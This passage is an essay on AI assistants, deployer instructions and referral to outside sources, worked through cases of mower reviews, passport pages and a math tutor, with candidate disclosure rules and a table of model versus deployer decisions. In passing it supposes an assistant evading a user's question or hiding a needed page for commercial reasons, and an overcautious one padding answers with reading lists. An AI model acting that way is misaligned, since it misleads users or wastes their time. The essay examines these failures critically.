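**The mowers.** Suppose the deployer is a shop that sells only the mower the reviewers liked less. The user has asked which mower the reviewers prefer, and that question has one true answer. An instruction to promote the shop's pages can affect what the model says after giving the answer, but not the answer itself. If the shop has told its assistant to discuss only its own stock, the model can say that it can't report on outside reviews. The user then knows to look elsewhere, and both documents would allow that reply. Saying that the reviewers "had good things to say about both" would be worse than refusing, even if it were true.

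The model should also say so if the deployer sells one of the mowers or earns a commission on it. Supporters of house rules should agree, since their view relies on disclosure.

**The passport.** The answer needs to include the official page, because that is where people find the current fee and form and, in many cases, apply. A model that took "keep users in the app" literally would withhold a page the user needs to get a passport. It is hard to see a legitimate reason for a deployer to want that, so the constitution's standard for operators would not support it.

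A harder case is a travel company that charges $60 on top of the government's fee to submit the form. On the house-rules view, the company may list its own service first if it states the price and says it isn't the government. On the user-only view, the official page should come first, because most people could get the same passport for $60 less. On either view, the model would have to mention that people can apply directly.

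### Rules that might cover referrals

The rule "Link whenever the source adds something the user needs" gets most of these cases right. It fails when the model can't tell what the user needs, as with someone who is canning beans but doesn't mention it. It also fails on a voice assistant in a car, where a link is useless and the model has to say the important part aloud. And a deployer could satisfy the rule with a bare citation that hardly anyone opens. The rule works better if it also requires the model to say what the page adds.

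"Never conceal that a better source exists" has a different problem because "conceal" is ambiguous. If it includes staying silent, every shop assistant breaks the rule by not mentioning a competitor's better page. If it means only denying that the source exists, an answer engine can comply by never mentioning it. The Spec also has a case where silence is right because it benefits the user. A math tutor has instructions to give hints and not the solution, and in the approved reply the tutor refuses to solve the problem even when the student demands it. A full worked solution is surely online somewhere, but pointing to it would defeat the lesson.

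That suggests a third rule: "Give the answer you would give if the deployer earned nothing from it, then add any promotion with a label." This works well for the questions about the mowers and the passport. But a garden shop can reasonably limit its assistant to garden products, and the rule would seem to make the assistant review every competitor first. The rule also doesn't help if the deployer's system fetched only its partners' pages.

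A combination does better than any of these alone:

- Answer the question, without holding anything back to encourage a click or a longer conversation.
- If the user needs something that the answer leaves out, name the page that has it and say what it adds.
- If the deployer's instructions rule that out, say what kind of help is missing, so that the user can look elsewhere.
- Label anything the deployer is promoting, and never deny that there are alternatives.

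The third of these extends Anthropic's duty to admit a limit so that it also covers answers that are adequate but incomplete. It lets the shop keep customers' attention on its own goods, but it doesn't let an answer engine keep users by hiding that a page would help them. Most deployers would presumably dislike that restriction.

The combination can still fail. A model can't name a page it never fetched or heard of. A cautious model might assume users always need more and add a reading list even when asked for the boiling point of water, which wastes time and teaches people to ignore the links that matter. The easy half of the 800-question test would catch that. The rules also give almost no guidance on choosing among five equally good gardening sites, though the model has to name one or two and the sites it names get the visits.

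### What the model can't decide

OpenAI says the Spec describes "the model, not the entire product", but many of the decisions that matter most to publishers are about the product. The model determines the wording of an answer and often which sources it names. The deployer decides which pages the model can read, whether links open the source or another search, how large the links are, and what appears above and below the answer. Google also decides whether an overview appears at all. Nearly all the loss of clicks in the randomized experiment came from overviews at the top of the page, and the model can't change an overview's position by writing it differently.

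| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether the answer includes the warning about grass | The model |
| Whether it names the review and says why to open it | The model, within the deployer's instructions |
| Whether the review was among the pages it read | The deployer's search system, sometimes with the model choosing the searches |
| Whether the name is a link, and where the link goes | Usually the interface |
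| Whether an ad for herbicide appears beside it | The deployer's advertising system |
| Whether the user can turn the answer off | The deployer |

A model can partly protect users from a bad interface by naming sources in plain words. If the app removes a link or sends it to another search, users can still look up "the State Department's passport page", but they can't follow "see the source below". Naming the source adds only a few words, and a model can do it in any interface.

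Disclosure is harder, because the model may not have the relevant information. A shop's model can report that it has instructions to favor the shop's products. But if an engineer has set the search system to fetch partners' pages first and the model's instructions don't mention it, the model could honestly tell a user that it has no commercial bias, and only the deployer can disclose the arrangement.
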